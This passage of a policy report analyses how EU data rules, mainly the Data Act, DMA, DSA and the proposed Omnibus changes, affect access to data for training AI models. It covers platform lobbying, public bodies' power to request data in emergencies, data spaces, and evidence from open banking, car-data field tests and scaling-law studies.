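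It is not settled whether paid access to an AI model counts as such a service. Article 2(8) requires on-demand access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources". Gauci argues that an interface through which businesses use a model and pay by volume meets this test, because the customer is in substance buying computing. He thinks the argument is even stronger for Azure OpenAI Service and Amazon Bedrock, which offer models on top of an existing cloud.

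An ordinary consumer chatbot probably falls outside the definition, much like the Commission's example of a music streaming service, whose customers pay for music rather than computing. Gauci places business subscriptions between consumer chatbots and cloud services. The more a customer can configure, such as how long the service keeps data or which adapted models it runs, the more the service resembles a cloud service. Article 31(1) relaxes several duties for services built mainly around one customer's needs.

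A model provider could object that its customers configure very little, since they only send and receive text while the provider decides which processors do the work. That is a reasonable reading of "configurable", and the Court of Justice has not ruled on it. But customers can increase their use a thousandfold overnight and stop the next day, which fits the words "scalable" and "elastic", and those who depend on one model face the kind of lock-in that the chapter is meant to reduce.

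Suppose a repair firm has used a rented model to answer 300,000 customer questions. If the chapter applies, the firm can export the questions, the answers and the examples it used to adapt the model, but not the model's weights. It can then use the exported data to adapt a different model. The provider's terms may forbid using the answers to build a competing model, though a repair firm's support assistant would hardly compete with a general model.

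Any parameters that the provider adjusted for the firm are harder to classify. They could be exportable because the firm's data helped to generate them. But they usually work only with the provider's own model and may reveal something about it, so the provider could call them a trade secret. The firm loses fairly little if it has kept its examples, because it can repeat the adaptation elsewhere. The chapter never gives the firm a right to other customers' data.

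### How the platforms fought the access duties

*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, describes the campaign against the DMA and DSA between 2020 and 2022. A leaked Google memo set out a plan to "reset the political narrative" with the help of academics, think-tanks and transatlantic allies. Before the Commission had published its proposals, a Google-funded study by the think-tank ECIPE predicted that the EU would lose two million jobs and €85 billion in GDP because of the new rules. The Commission's former chief competition economist rejected the figures.

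Another group, the Connected Commerce Council, sent members of Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of small firms. When journalists contacted the firms, most did not remember signing. Google funded the group's EU work, and the group told SOMO that it discloses this partnership on its website.

This campaign was mostly about the laws as a whole. The clearest evidence from those years of lobbying on the access duties is an e-mail, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, in which Google told the Swedish government that it opposed Parliament's plan to let non-profit organisations obtain data under the DSA. Google thought the category was so broad that it endangered users' privacy and confidential information. It also wanted the power to block individual researchers. Spotify, a European company, lobbied to protect trade secrets in the rules on recommender systems.

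Google got only part of what it wanted. Civil society organisations that do scientific research can qualify under Article 40, and the regulator decides which researchers get access. But a platform can ask the regulator to change a data request that would endanger the platform's security or trade secrets.

The evidence from 2026 is more detailed, because the Commission required Alphabet to answer written questions about its lobbying. During the consultation on the search data, which drew just over 140 contributions, Alphabet contacted more than 60 academics, think-tanks, advertisers and others. At least 30 of them then wrote to the Commission, most with views close to Alphabet's. At least 18 respondents had recent ties to the company, such as funding, membership or employment, and Alphabet confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

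Alphabet warned in one of its leaflets that the data would be released "in the wild", although only audited companies bound by contract would receive it. The Commission is Alphabet's opponent in court and has an interest in presenting the campaign in a bad light, but it took the main facts from the company's own replies and said it had judged each contribution on its merits. In its response to the DMA review, Google (2025) had described its dialogue with the Commission as "early and constructive", while the Commission complained in the decision of delayed and incomplete replies.

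The platforms can afford more lobbying. According to SOMO, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, probably a little more than the ten biggest spenders on digital policy declared in total in 2021.

Some of the companies' objections are stronger than others. AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) reports that Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, objected that private searches would reach "unfamiliar companies" without users' knowledge or consent, endangering trade secrets and national security. The privacy concern is serious for search data, because users chose Google and not the recipients. It is much weaker for transfers under Article 6(9), which users request themselves. On security, Google may refuse companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by certain foreign states, and can ask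 the Commission for further exemptions.

The investment argument resembles the manufacturers' argument about valve readings, since a recipient could train a model to imitate Google's ranking program using the order of its search results. However, Google collects the data while running a search engine that has held more than 90% of the European market for decades. Google may charge more if it can show that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting it, which seems unlikely.

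### How exclusive the platforms' access is now

The platforms are about to lose part of their exclusive control of search data, but they will keep most of their advantage in everything else. If the July decision is upheld on appeal, Google's competitors will be able to use the data to build better search engines and better-informed chatbots, but not to train their main language models.

Public posts are difficult to collect in bulk because platforms put them behind logins, block crawlers or sell access. Reddit, for example, agreed in 2024 to license its posts to Google for about $60 million a year. Meta can train on every public post by adult users in the EU who have not objected, whereas a competitor has to scrape what it can reach or persuade users one at a time to share their data. Competitors have even less access to viewing histories and records of how long people looked at a post, because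 these are not public and cannot be scraped.

Chatbot conversations are probably the most useful data for improving a chatbot, since they show where people rephrase a question or give up. Hardly any rules require companies to share them with rivals. The decision on Google's search data covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI answers inside Google Search, but for AI Mode Google has to share only the first query of each session. The Commission deferred the terms for Gemini to later talks. The DMA does not require OpenAI or Anthropic to share conversations, because they are not gatekeepers.

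A newcomer can instead collect its own conversations. WildChat, an academic project, gathered a million by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they typed. ChatGPT itself was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025.

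## Access for public bodies and researchers, and shared data pools

Companies can keep most of their data from rivals, but Chapter V of the Data Act lets a public body demand it without a request from any user. This power covers any private-sector data, including sales records, derived data and other information outside the access right for connected products. A public body can use it only when it has an "exceptional need". Parliament and the Council narrowed that condition in 2023, and the Commission now wants to limit it to public emergencies. For most AI developers, the practical alternative is voluntary sharing through data pools that the EU helps to fund.

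### Exceptional need in the 2022 proposal

During the Covid-19 pandemic, mobile operators voluntarily gave the European Commission aggregated location data. The Commission then proposed a legal duty to share data. In its consultation, 80% of academic and research institutions wanted action on companies sharing data with government, more than twice the proportion of businesses that did.

Article 15 of the proposal recognised an exceptional need in three situations:

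- **Responding to a public emergency**, such as an epidemic, a natural disaster or a major cyberattack.
- **Preventing an emergency or helping recovery from one**, if the request was limited in time and scope. Under recital 58, the request also had to be reasonably close to the emergency.
- **Carrying out a task that the law explicitly gives the public body**, if it could not do so without the data. The body also had to show either that it could not get the data in time by other means, including buying it, or that a request would substantially reduce paperwork for companies.

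The clause on reducing paperwork favoured public bodies. For example, a statistical office that surveys thousands of shops about prices could have demanded till records from a few large chains to spare the other shops the survey, without first offering to buy them.

Under the proposal, a public body requesting data from a company had to state the purpose and duration of the use and publish the request online. Companies had to supply data for an emergency response free of charge. In other cases they could charge their costs plus a reasonable margin, because the Commission expected those requests to be more frequent (recital 67). Small and micro firms were exempt. Article 16 excluded requests for criminal investigations, tax and customs, so a police force could not have used these rules to obtain training data for a crime-prediction model.

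Article 21 let the public body pass the data to researchers for work compatible with the original purpose, and to statistical offices for official statistics. Recipients had to be non-profit or have a public-interest mission recognised in law. This provision is separate from researchers' access to large platforms under the Digital Services Act.

### How the power shrank

In their 2022 joint opinion, the data protection authorities questioned whether public bodies' proposed power to demand data was necessary and proportionate. The 2023 law lets public bodies demand personal data only to respond to an emergency, and only if non-personal data is not enough. It also drops the proposal's clause on paperwork. The table compares the proposal with the 2023 law and the Omnibus changes in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

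| | 2022 proposal | 2023 law, in force now | Commission's Omnibus proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Data necessary for the response | Only if the body cannot get the data in time by other means | Broadly the same |
| Other cases | Preventing or recovering from an emergency, or any explicit legal task that meets the conditions | Specific non-personal data for an explicit legal task, after exhausting all other means | Mitigating or recovering from an emergency, or producing statistics related to one |
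| Small and micro firms | Exempt | Exempt except in emergency response | Same |
| Payment | Free for emergency response, otherwise costs plus a margin | Same, but small and micro firms may charge in emergencies | Same |
| Time to refuse or seek changes | 5 working days in emergencies, otherwise 15 | 5 or 30 | 5 or 30 |

The 2023 law gives official statistics as an example of a legal task that can justify a request for data. It also requires that when an authority requests data from a company in another country, the authority in the company's own country examine the request, which it can reject.

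The Omnibus would replace Articles 14 and 15 with a single Article 15a. A statistical office could then demand till records to measure the effect of a flood on food prices, but not to calculate ordinary inflation. The new article would also drop the 2023 law's requirement that a body exhaust all other means before demanding data to mitigate an emergency or recover from it.

### The dispute over emergencies

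The Commission argues that the change would ease the burden on companies while keeping the power to request data in crises. Businesses have a reasonable case. Public bodies have so many legal tasks that a company cannot easily predict who will ask for what. For each request, the company must find the data, remove personal details and check for trade secrets, and it is paid afterwards. Governments can also buy data or pass a specific reporting law, which gives companies more warning and parliaments more control.

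EDRi objects that the emergency-only model would leave authorities dependent on voluntary sharing or on buying data for health systems, environmental monitoring and market surveillance, often on terms that favour large providers. Small administrations would find the cost hardest to bear. EDRi also thinks "public emergency" is open to broad interpretation, so the change could fail to prevent overreach. It wants a strictly limited power for emergencies and a separate one for other cases, with precise legal thresholds and independent oversight instead of the vague concept of exceptional need.

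EDRi somewhat overstates its point about interpretation, because Article 2(29) requires an authority to determine or officially declare the emergency under existing procedures, and the situation must be limited in time. Its objection to losing the other cases is stronger. The 2023 law already requires a public body to try everything else first, so many burdensome requests seem unlikely to get through. The Commission proposed to abolish this part of the law less than ten weeks after it began to apply, which was too early to know whether anyone would misuse it or use it at all.

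Member states have also discussed how usable the remaining power would be. In comments collected by the Council of the EU in June 2026, Czechia asked for the return of Article 17(6), which obliges the Commission to draw up a model template for requests. A template could help a local authority responding to a flood, which would have to meet about ten formal requirements before a company had to answer.

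### Could Chapter V train an epidemic model?

A national health institute might want a model that forecasts hospital admissions in each district two weeks ahead. Useful inputs would include daily counts of phones moving between districts, pharmacy sales of fever medicine and average resting pulse rates from smartwatches. Companies hold all three, and district-level figures are usually not personal data if each covers enough people.

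The institute would ideally train the model before an epidemic. In a quiet year, with no emergency close, it could not have used the proposal's power to request data to prevent one. It could have requested data if it had a legal duty to forecast epidemics. The 2023 law keeps this second route for non-personal data, but the institute must first try to buy the data at market rates, and some mobile operators sell movement statistics. Under the Omnibus proposal, the institute would have to wait for an emergency.

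Once the authorities have declared an epidemic, the institute can get the phone records free of charge. Its request should list training and updating the model as intended uses, because Article 19 forbids any use incompatible with the stated purpose. Forecasting the next wave of the same disease would be compatible, but using the records to train a model for planning new roads would not.

In a country with 400 districts, 26 weeks of data would give 10,400 examples, but they would all come from one epidemic. The model could learn how that disease spread under that year's restrictions and still forecast the next epidemic badly. The institute could also ask for older records that the companies still have, if it can show that the epidemic response requires them.

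When the institute no longer needs the data for the stated purpose, it must erase it and tell the company. As with the farmers' readings, this duty covers the data and probably not the weights of a model that has not memorised any of it. The institute could therefore keep using the forecasting model, but it could not retrain the model with a better method or check the original records if someone later found an error. The law makes an exception where rules on public access to documents require archiving, but that exception does not clearly permit new training. The institute would do better to ask the company to agree to longer use, since the Act does not affect voluntary arrangements.

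University researchers who receive the data may keep it for up to six months after the institute erases its copy. That is enough time to finish a study, but not to maintain a model over several epidemics.

The institute may delegate functions to an outside company under a public agreement, so it could hire a commercial developer to build the model. The developer would have to follow the same rules on purpose and erasure, and could not add the data to its own training sets. Article 19(2) of the final law also forbids using the data to develop a connected product or related service that competes with the data holder's.

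A company cannot easily get around these limits by funding a university laboratory. The proposal excluded research organisations under the "decisive influence" of companies. The final law lowers the threshold to "significant influence", if that influence is likely to give the company preferential access to the results. A laboratory would probably not qualify if a drug company funded it and saw its forecasts a month before everyone else.

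Chapter V can therefore support small models for a specific public task, especially those that need current data more than a long history, but it is of little use for building a lasting training set. The 2023 law helps official statistics a little more. A statistical office could use till records to train a model that sorts products into the categories of a price index. Its request must be limited in time, however, so it probably could not get a permanent monthly feed.

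### Data spaces

The EU has also tried to persuade companies to share data. A common European data space is a set of shared technical systems and rules through which organisations in one field, such as health or transport, can offer data to each other. The rules determine who may see the data and for what purpose. The data can stay on each participant's servers instead of moving to a central database.

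The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) reports that the Commission invested €336 million in 14 data spaces between 2021 and 2024. One of them, for cancer images, should contain more than 60 million anonymised images by 2027 and includes annotations, such as a doctor's marking of a tumour. The Data Act's access right excludes such expert labels, so a voluntary pool can be more useful for training than the access right if the people who made the labels agree to share them.

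Health is also the main exception to the voluntary approach. Under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make it available for secondary use, meaning purposes other than treating the patient. Developers will be able to apply to a public body for a permit, and training AI for health care is one of the permitted purposes. They will work in a secure environment and can take out only anonymous results. Most health data will become available this way from March 2029, and genomic and some other data by March 2031. The epidemic institute might eventually find this route more useful than Chapter V.

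### What the Data Union Strategy offers

The Commission calls data scarcity a "structural bottleneck" for AI. It cites estimates that the datasets used to train language models double in size about every six months, and that developers could exhaust publicly available training data between 2026 and 2032.

These estimates mostly concern text, and a shortage of text calls for more text or better training methods. European manufacturers and start-ups also lack sensor records, which are plentiful but are held on other companies' servers, so these firms need access. The strategy's measures address both shortages.

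For text, the Commission planned to make more than 30 million digitised works from cultural institutions available for AI by the end of 2026, and to add to the public datasets that governments must release free of charge, for instance court records. It also wants public broadcasters to license their archives. The EU's language data collection contains 477 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 31 times as many, so the Commission is generous in describing the collection as comparable to leading training datasets. The collection is probably more valuable for smaller languages, for which developers find little text elsewhere.

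The main new offer for industrial data is the data lab, a service centre that helps companies combine and prepare data for AI. The first labs belong to the AI Factories, EU-supported centres that give developers access to supercomputers. The labs' services include cleaning and labelling data, removing personal details, generating synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones) and advising on the law.

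The strategy describes a company that needs sensor data from several manufacturers to predict faults in electric cars. The manufacturers hesitate to share it because of trade secrets, privacy and competition law. The lab could arrange federated learning, so that the records never leave the manufacturers' own servers. It would also convert their sensor data into a common format, since a model cannot learn much from temperature readings if one car records them every second and another every ten minutes.

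Competition law is an obstacle to data pools because rivals that pool records may learn about each other's costs or production. The Commission promised guidance on lawful pooling and quoted Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which went further and proposed protecting such pools from antitrust enforcement. That would make pooling easier, but it would also protect large manufacturers that kept newcomers out of their pool.

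### A service is not a right

The Commission states that participation in data labs is voluntary and that data holders decide how, when and by whom their data can be used. The start-up that wants to predict pump failures could ask a lab to approach the tractor maker, but neither the lab nor the start-up could compel the maker to take part. Under the Data Act, the maker must answer each farmer's request, regardless of its opinion of the start-up.

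Manufacturers that join a voluntary data pool can share much more than the Data Act requires, including repair histories, labels and records from their whole fleets going back before September 2025. But the companies with the most data have the least reason to join. If five small tractor makers had each recorded 40 pump failures, pooling would give them 200 failures to train on, and each would get a much better model. A large maker with 2,000 failures would gain little from the other 200 and would help its competitors catch up. Voluntary pools are therefore likely to work best among smaller companies, or on problems such as road safety that do not set one product apart from another.

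Data labs could also make the legal right easier to use. The start-up could ask 3,000 farmers to have their readings sent to a lab's secure environment, which would make it harder for the tractor maker to argue that the start-up could not protect the maker's trade secrets. The lab could also clean the data and match it with repair invoices, work that a small company might struggle to pay for.

Private data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that have data with those that want it, could serve some of the same purposes. The Omnibus would make their registration voluntary and reduce their duties, because the Commission thinks the present rules hold back a young industry. EDRi wants registration to stay compulsory, fearing that the label "trusted" would otherwise mean little. It also cites evidence that most data sharing happens outside these formal schemes, so lighter rules alone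 may not increase it much.

### What existed by late 2026

In November 2025 the Commission still said that data spaces had to move on from "pilot projects and fragmented initiatives". It planned around €100 million more for them from 2026. Future EU funding will favour health, transport, energy, public administration and the environment, while manufacturing and finance are to rely more on the market. This is awkward for developers of robots and maintenance models, because factory data is among the hardest to get without a manufacturer's consent.

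The infrastructure for data labs was further along than the data pools. EuroHPC, the EU body that buys and runs supercomputers, had chosen 19 sites for AI Factories by October 2025. The Commission scheduled the first labs for the end of that year but set no target for the number of datasets, participating companies or trained models. There is little public evidence so far that a developer has trained a competitive industrial model on data obtained through a lab.

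## Evidence on whether access rules change who can train models

With data pools still at an early stage, newcomers who want to train industrial models depend mainly on the user's right of access. The case for that right depends on five claims:

- Useful data lies unused on manufacturers' servers.
- Manufacturers will not share it voluntarily.
- Customers will exercise their right to have it sent elsewhere.
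- The companies that receive it can gather enough to train on.
- Better models and more competition will follow.

The evidence is best on how manufacturers behave and weakest on how many customers ask for their data.

### The forecast of €270 billion

When the Commission published the proposal in February 2022, it forecast that the new rules would add €270 billion to the EU's GDP by 2028, equal to almost 2% of its 2021 GDP. The forecast came from the impact assessment, which compared three packages of measures with a baseline of no EU action. The weakest package contained only non-binding measures, and the Commission chose the middle one.

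The €270 billion estimate covers the whole law, including cloud switching and access for public bodies, so it does not measure what the access right does for AI developers. Such an estimate also requires assumptions about how many users will request data and how much output each request will add. Neither number could be observed in 2022, because there was no general right of access to machine data.

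The final law also gave companies longer to prepare than the Commission had proposed, so the gains would now have to arrive in about two years. The figure is best read as an estimate of what the data might be worth if companies used it widely.

### Is the data unused?

According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)68* (2022), most data is unused "or its value is concentrated in the hands of relatively few large companies". In its announcement, the Commission said that 80% of industrial data is unused.

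A high share of unused data matters less than it seems to, because most sensor records are repetitive. After the first hundred hours of readings from a healthy pump, the next nine hundred add little, and a company may sensibly ignore them. A developer wants the rare records, such as those from the week before a breakdown.

The claim about concentration is better supported. In a letter published in *Automaker responses to Sen. Markey letter on privacy* (Office of Senator Markey, 2024), Ford told the US senator that it uses data from its customers' cars to develop autonomous driving and to find faults sooner. At least in the car industry, some of the most useful data is already in use, but only by the manufacturer. Any use of idle data by a newcomer would be a gain, but since manufacturers already train on this data, the gain from access depends on the newcomer building something they would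 not, or offering the same thing at a lower price.

### What manufacturers share without being forced

Car makers share a good deal of data voluntarily. In September 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and the non-profit Consumer Reports published a study of 21 car makers in the United States. Smalley (2026) reported in *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says* that 19 of them collected customers' private data and shared it widely. Of the 30 phone apps the researchers examined, 28 sent data to at least one advertising or analytics company, and 7 sent names, e-mail addresses or precise locations.

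Companies in Europe also traded vehicle data before the Data Act applied. Copenhagen Economics' *A study on the market for in vehicle data* (2024), which the car makers' association ACEA commissioned, lists the ten data points that other companies most often requested from one manufacturer.

Manufacturers have been less willing to share data with companies that compete with their workshops. Fiat Chrysler's Italian subsidiary, now part of Stellantis, required independent mechanics to register, log in to its server and pay for a subscription before their diagnostic tools could access a car's data stream. The workshop chain A.T.U. and the windscreen repairer Carglass sued under a 2018 EU regulation on vehicle approval, which requires manufacturers to give access to repair information. In October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the manufacturer.

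The Commission's premise is therefore too broad. Manufacturers will sell data, or give it to a partner, when it suits them. They are reluctant to share it with anyone who would take their repair customers, as many developers of maintenance models would.

### Oxera's warning about investment

The most developed economic objection is that access rules could reduce the supply of data. The economics consultancy Oxera makes this argument in *Data Act proposals* (2022), a review commissioned by Google, which the proposal would have barred from receiving data. Oxera agrees that several companies can use the same data at once, but argues that producing it is costly. If competitors can use a company's readings, the company earns less from its sensors and may install fewer of them, leaving less data to share. Competition would then increase in the short term, but there would be less innovation later.

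Oxera's main evidence comes from telecoms. EU rules required owners of broadband networks to give competitors access at cost-based prices. According to a 2009 study that Oxera cites, the regulation reduced the stock of telecoms infrastructure by about €16 billion, or 23%. New entrants invested more, but not enough to offset the fall in investment by established operators.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a network owner earns its money by selling access to the network, while a tractor maker earns most of its money from tractors and fits a pressure sensor because the tractor needs one. The final law also lets the maker charge large recipients a margin, which partly addresses Oxera's concern.

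Oxera also cites Tesla, which installs sensors in its cars and sells driving software by subscription. Oxera argues that this investment loses value if another company can use the data to offer competing software. But competing software would also have to control the steering and brakes, and the Data Act gives access to data but not to a car's functions, which the Commission left to future rules for the car industry. Oxera's objection is stronger where a sensor exists mainly to sell a service, such as an optional soil scanner that a tractor maker sells cheaply in the hope of later subscriptions.

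Oxera also observes that much data is not unique, since several devices and apps may record the same person's location. Hydraulic pressure data is not available from several sources in this way. Where data is, competitors have less need for an access right, but a company also loses less by sharing it.

Nobody can yet test the prediction that companies will leave sensors out. They design cars and tractors years before selling them, so fifteen months of the law's operation is too short a time to show a change.

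### How many customers will ask?

There is no official count of user requests under the Data Act, and there seems to be no large survey either. The nearest precedent is probably open banking in the United Kingdom, where the nine largest banks have had to let customers share their account data with other companies since January 2018. The scheme had about 1 million users after two years and about 15 million after seven and a half, in a country with roughly 55 million adults.

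An access right can therefore reach a large share of the public, but slowly and with help. The banks had to build a standard interface, a dedicated body oversaw the work, and users benefited immediately, for example by seeing all their accounts in one app. By contrast, a farmer who shares readings to train a pump model gets nothing at first, and tractor makers have no common interface.

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think-tank whose members include regulators and companies, published an early academic assessment of the proposal in March 2023. Amazon, Huawei, Vodafone and the French and Irish telecoms regulators supported the project. Krämer, Colangelo, Richter and colleagues (2023) accept much of the Commission's diagnosis, including that the GDPR's portability right is too narrow to give users control over machine data. They also report that earlier voluntary codes for cloud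 switching attracted only a few companies.

Two of its four authors, Jan Krämer and Daniel Schnurr, had already explained the limits of a right that each user exercises separately, in a 2020 CERRE study with Sally Broughton Micova. Transfers at a user's request give a newcomer detailed records of a few people, but a broad sample requires the holder to share anonymised records of many people in bulk. The Data Act relies on transfers at the user's request, but training usually also needs a broad sample.

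This doubt is weaker for business customers. An agricultural contractor with 150 tractors can authorise the transfer of all the tractors' data in one agreement, and a leasing company that owns thousands of machines also counts as a user. A developer who approaches fleet owners first may need twenty agreements instead of three thousand.

### What CARUSO found when it tested the car makers

The most direct evidence on the law's first year comes from CARUSO, a German company that runs a marketplace for vehicle data. *One year of the Data Act* (2026), an event announcement by FIGIEFA, the European federation of independent parts distributors, reports that CARUSO examined how more than 25 vehicle manufacturers were applying the law. It looked at the conditions for access and whether the data needed for 12 specific uses was available.

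CARUSO was due to present the results in Brussels on 12 October 2026, at an event with a panel named "closing the gap between needs and reality". The announcement does not include the results.

Jens Knodel, CARUSO's platform director, presented the company's previous field test in March 2026 at a conference of CLEPA, the association of car parts suppliers. CLEPA's *EU aftermarket ecosystem calls for stronger guidance on Data Act* reports that the amount of data shared varied widely between manufacturers, that standardised real-time data was lacking, and that doubts remained about whether prices were fair and transparent. Manufacturers also interpreted the law's conditions differently. Auto Innovations' *Data regulation reshapes European automotive aftermarket* adds that they differed in the format of the data and in how often recipients could get it.

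CARUSO and its audience have a stake in these findings. CARUSO earns money when vehicle data is shared, and its customers are repairers, parts makers and insurers who want more of that data. But CARUSO is also most useful when data formats differ, because its marketplace converts 25 formats into one. Manufacturers could easily disprove the finding that they offer different data if it were wrong, so that finding deserves more trust than CLEPA's judgement that the law is not yet enough to inspire investors.

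The tests also measure only what manufacturers offer. They do not show how many drivers made a request or whether any recipient trained a model on the data.

Differences between manufacturers' data are a bigger problem for training than for repair. A workshop can handle one car at a time in whatever format its data arrives, but a developer who wants one model for all brands needs the same measurements from each. In Messe Frankfurt's *CLEPA on the Data Act*, CLEPA's Frank Schlehuber says the suppliers want the same minimum set of 40 to 50 data points for every vehicle. That would be enough for many insurance and fleet services, but a driving model also needs images.

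### Enforcement and court cases

Most member states had no designated authority to enforce the Data Act during its first year. Cullen International's *Competent authorities for EU data rules* (2026) found that only 6 of the 21 member states surveyed had designated their authorities by August 2026. *Regulating data* (2026), a monthly newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, covers all 27 and lists Denmark, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Malta and the Netherlands as having implemented the law, France as having done so in part, and the other 20 as pending.

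The duty to share data applies in every country, whether or not the country has an authority to enforce it. But in a country without one, a start-up has nowhere to complain if a manufacturer ignores its request, and must sue or give up. A manufacturer there that withholds trade secrets also has no authority to notify.

Germany matters most for industrial data because so many car and machine makers are based there. Its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), became responsible for enforcing the Data Act on 30 May 2026, eight and a half months after the Act began to apply. It has since published forms that manufacturers must use to report that they are withholding data. Manufacturers must state the product, the type of data, their reasons, and whether a user or a third party is affected. If the Bundesnetzagentur published totals from these forms, they would be the first official figures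 on refusals.

Other parts of the system were also late. The Commission did not publish draft guidelines on reasonable compensation until February 2026, according to a Simmons & Simmons newsletter, and this delay helps to explain the doubts about prices in CARUSO's field test. The newsletter first covered the Bundesnetzagentur's guidance on certifying dispute settlement bodies at the end of July.

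There appears to be no published court ruling yet on the Data Act's access right. The lawsuits over vehicle data that Taylor Wessing (2026) describes as an intensive litigation practice rest on the older vehicle regulation, but they show how long a manufacturer can resist access rules. That regulation applied from September 2020, and the Court of Justice ruled on the Stellantis case three years later. Osborne Clarke's *Cologne Regional Court decides* (2024), written by the winning side's lawyers, reports that Stellantis then argued before the Regional Court in Cologne that the Court of Justice had overlooked important points. The Cologne court rejected this argument in May 2024, almost four years after the regulation took effect. Few start-ups can wait that long, although a chain of workshops can.

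### A training set built one farmer at a time

An example illustrates the effect of take-up. Suppose that 100,000 tractors of one model range are in use, each working 600 hours a year and sending one reading a minute, or 36,000 readings a year. Each year, 2% of the tractors have a pump failure. A start-up asks every owner for access to the data under an agreement that names training as a purpose. The farmers who agree can find a repair invoice for two thirds of their tractors' failures.

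| Owners who agree | Tractors | Readings a year | Pump failures a year | Failures with an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 36 million | 20 | 13 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 108 million | 60 | 40 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 360 million | 200 | 133 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 1.08 billion | 600 | 400 |
| The maker's whole fleet | 100,000 | 3.6 billion | 2,000 | Depends on its workshops' records |

The start-up has 108 million readings from 3,000 tractors but only 40 confirmed failures, and it has to keep some of those failures out of training to test the model. If it sets aside 10 and the model catches 7, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval). If the maker sets aside 500 failures and its model catches 350, the plausible range is 66% to 74%. The start-up's model might be better than the maker's, but the start-up could not show that to a customer.

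At the €4 per tractor assumed earlier, the readings would cost €12,000 a year. The larger obstacle is finding and persuading 3,000 farmers, which would cost far more.

This calculation assumes that the farmers who agree are typical. Suppose instead that half of the 100,000 tractors are newer and 1% of them fail each year, while 3% of the older half fail. Owners of newer tractors use the maker's app more, and 5% of them agree, compared with 1% of owners of older tractors. The start-up still gets data from 3,000 tractors, but 2,500 of them are newer. The data include 25 failures among newer tractors and 15 among older ones, a total of 40 instead of 60. Older tractors account for three quarters of all failures in the fleet but fewer than half of those in the training set.

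The start-up can correct the imbalance by giving each older tractor five times as much weight, because each stands for 100 tractors in the fleet and each newer one for 20. But weighting cannot add breakdowns that the start-up never saw. The effective size of a weighted sample is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 2,000² ÷ (25 × 20² + 15 × 100²), or 25. The 40 failures therefore carry about as much information as 25 drawn evenly from the fleet, and the start-up has invoices for only two thirds of them.

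To get around the shortage, the start-up can train a model on normal operation, for which it has millions of readings, and flag any pump that departs from the pattern. This needs few failures for training, but still enough to check how many alarms are false. The start-up can also wait, since five years at 3% would bring 300 failures if no farmer withdrew. Or it can add data from other makers' tractors, if it can reconcile their formats.

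Data intermediaries could take over some of the recruiting, but they are only starting. The Bundesnetzagentur issued its first label for such a service on 16 November 2026, more than three years after the EU law that created the label began to apply.

### How much more data improves a model

Research on driving suggests that larger models trained on more data perform better. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel, Ettinger and colleagues at Waymo trained a family of models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how road users move and to plan the car's own path. Performance followed a power law in the computing power used for training, so each doubling brought a similar proportional gain. The models also drove better in simulation, which matters because a model can predict well and still drive badly. As computing power increased, it was best to enlarge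 both the model and the dataset, with the model growing 1.5 times as fast.

For driving models, low take-up of the access right is a smaller problem than the data manufacturers keep. If each car covers 12,000 km a year at an average of 40 km/h, or 300 hours of driving, about 1,700 cars would reach half a million hours in a year. But Waymo's models work from the tracked positions of vehicles and pedestrians, which the access right excludes as derived data. A newcomer would have to calculate those positions from camera images, which most cars delete on board.

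Lin, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of robot tasks and tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times. Success in new places depended mainly on how many different environments and objects the training data included, and beyond a certain number, more demonstrations in the same place hardly helped. For two tasks, four people could collect enough data in one afternoon to reach about 90% success in unfamiliar surroundings.

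This result gives newcomers some encouragement, because a few hundred machines in varied places may be more useful than thousands in similar ones. A developer should therefore choose whom to ask as carefully as how many. But the result also shows that a small team can collect useful robot data without the access right. Larger companies also collect their own data. Generalist, an American robotics start-up, announced in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of robot manipulation data, which it gathered itself in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and that more data predictably improved performance on later tasks.

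There is less published evidence on maintenance, where breakdown records are commercially sensitive. The closest large study, *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov, Hortaçsu and Suzuki, 2019), found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved as the company observed a product for longer, with diminishing returns, but not as it added more products. If the same were true of predicting pump failures, a longer history for each pump would matter more than a larger number of tractors. That would favour manufacturers, since on the Commission's reading users can request only data generated after September 2025. The analogy is loose, however, because every product has sales to learn from, whereas most pumps never fail while they are being observed. A maintenance model therefore gains more from additional machines than a sales forecast gains from additional products.

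Together, these studies support the claim that more and better data improves models. They provide less evidence on whether data obtained through the access right would do so, because the researchers used complete records that they or their employers had collected for the purpose.

### Whether new competitors appear

Open banking again provides the best evidence on competition. Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, studied the 49 countries that had adopted open banking policies and found that adoption increased investment in financial technology start-ups. In the UK, small firms that shared their data were able to form new lending relationships. Governments often adopt such policies when their start-ups are already growing, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The study is still evidence that a right exercised by individual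 customers can bring new companies into a market.

The result applies only partly to AI training. A lender can judge an applicant from their own bank statements, so the first transfer is already useful. An analytics company that already has a good pump model can likewise use it on a single farmer's readings from the first day. A company without a model needs data from a few thousand farmers, or a few large fleets, before it can offer any of them a service. The access right is therefore likely to help established analytics firms win customers from manufacturers some years before it helps many newcomers train their own models.
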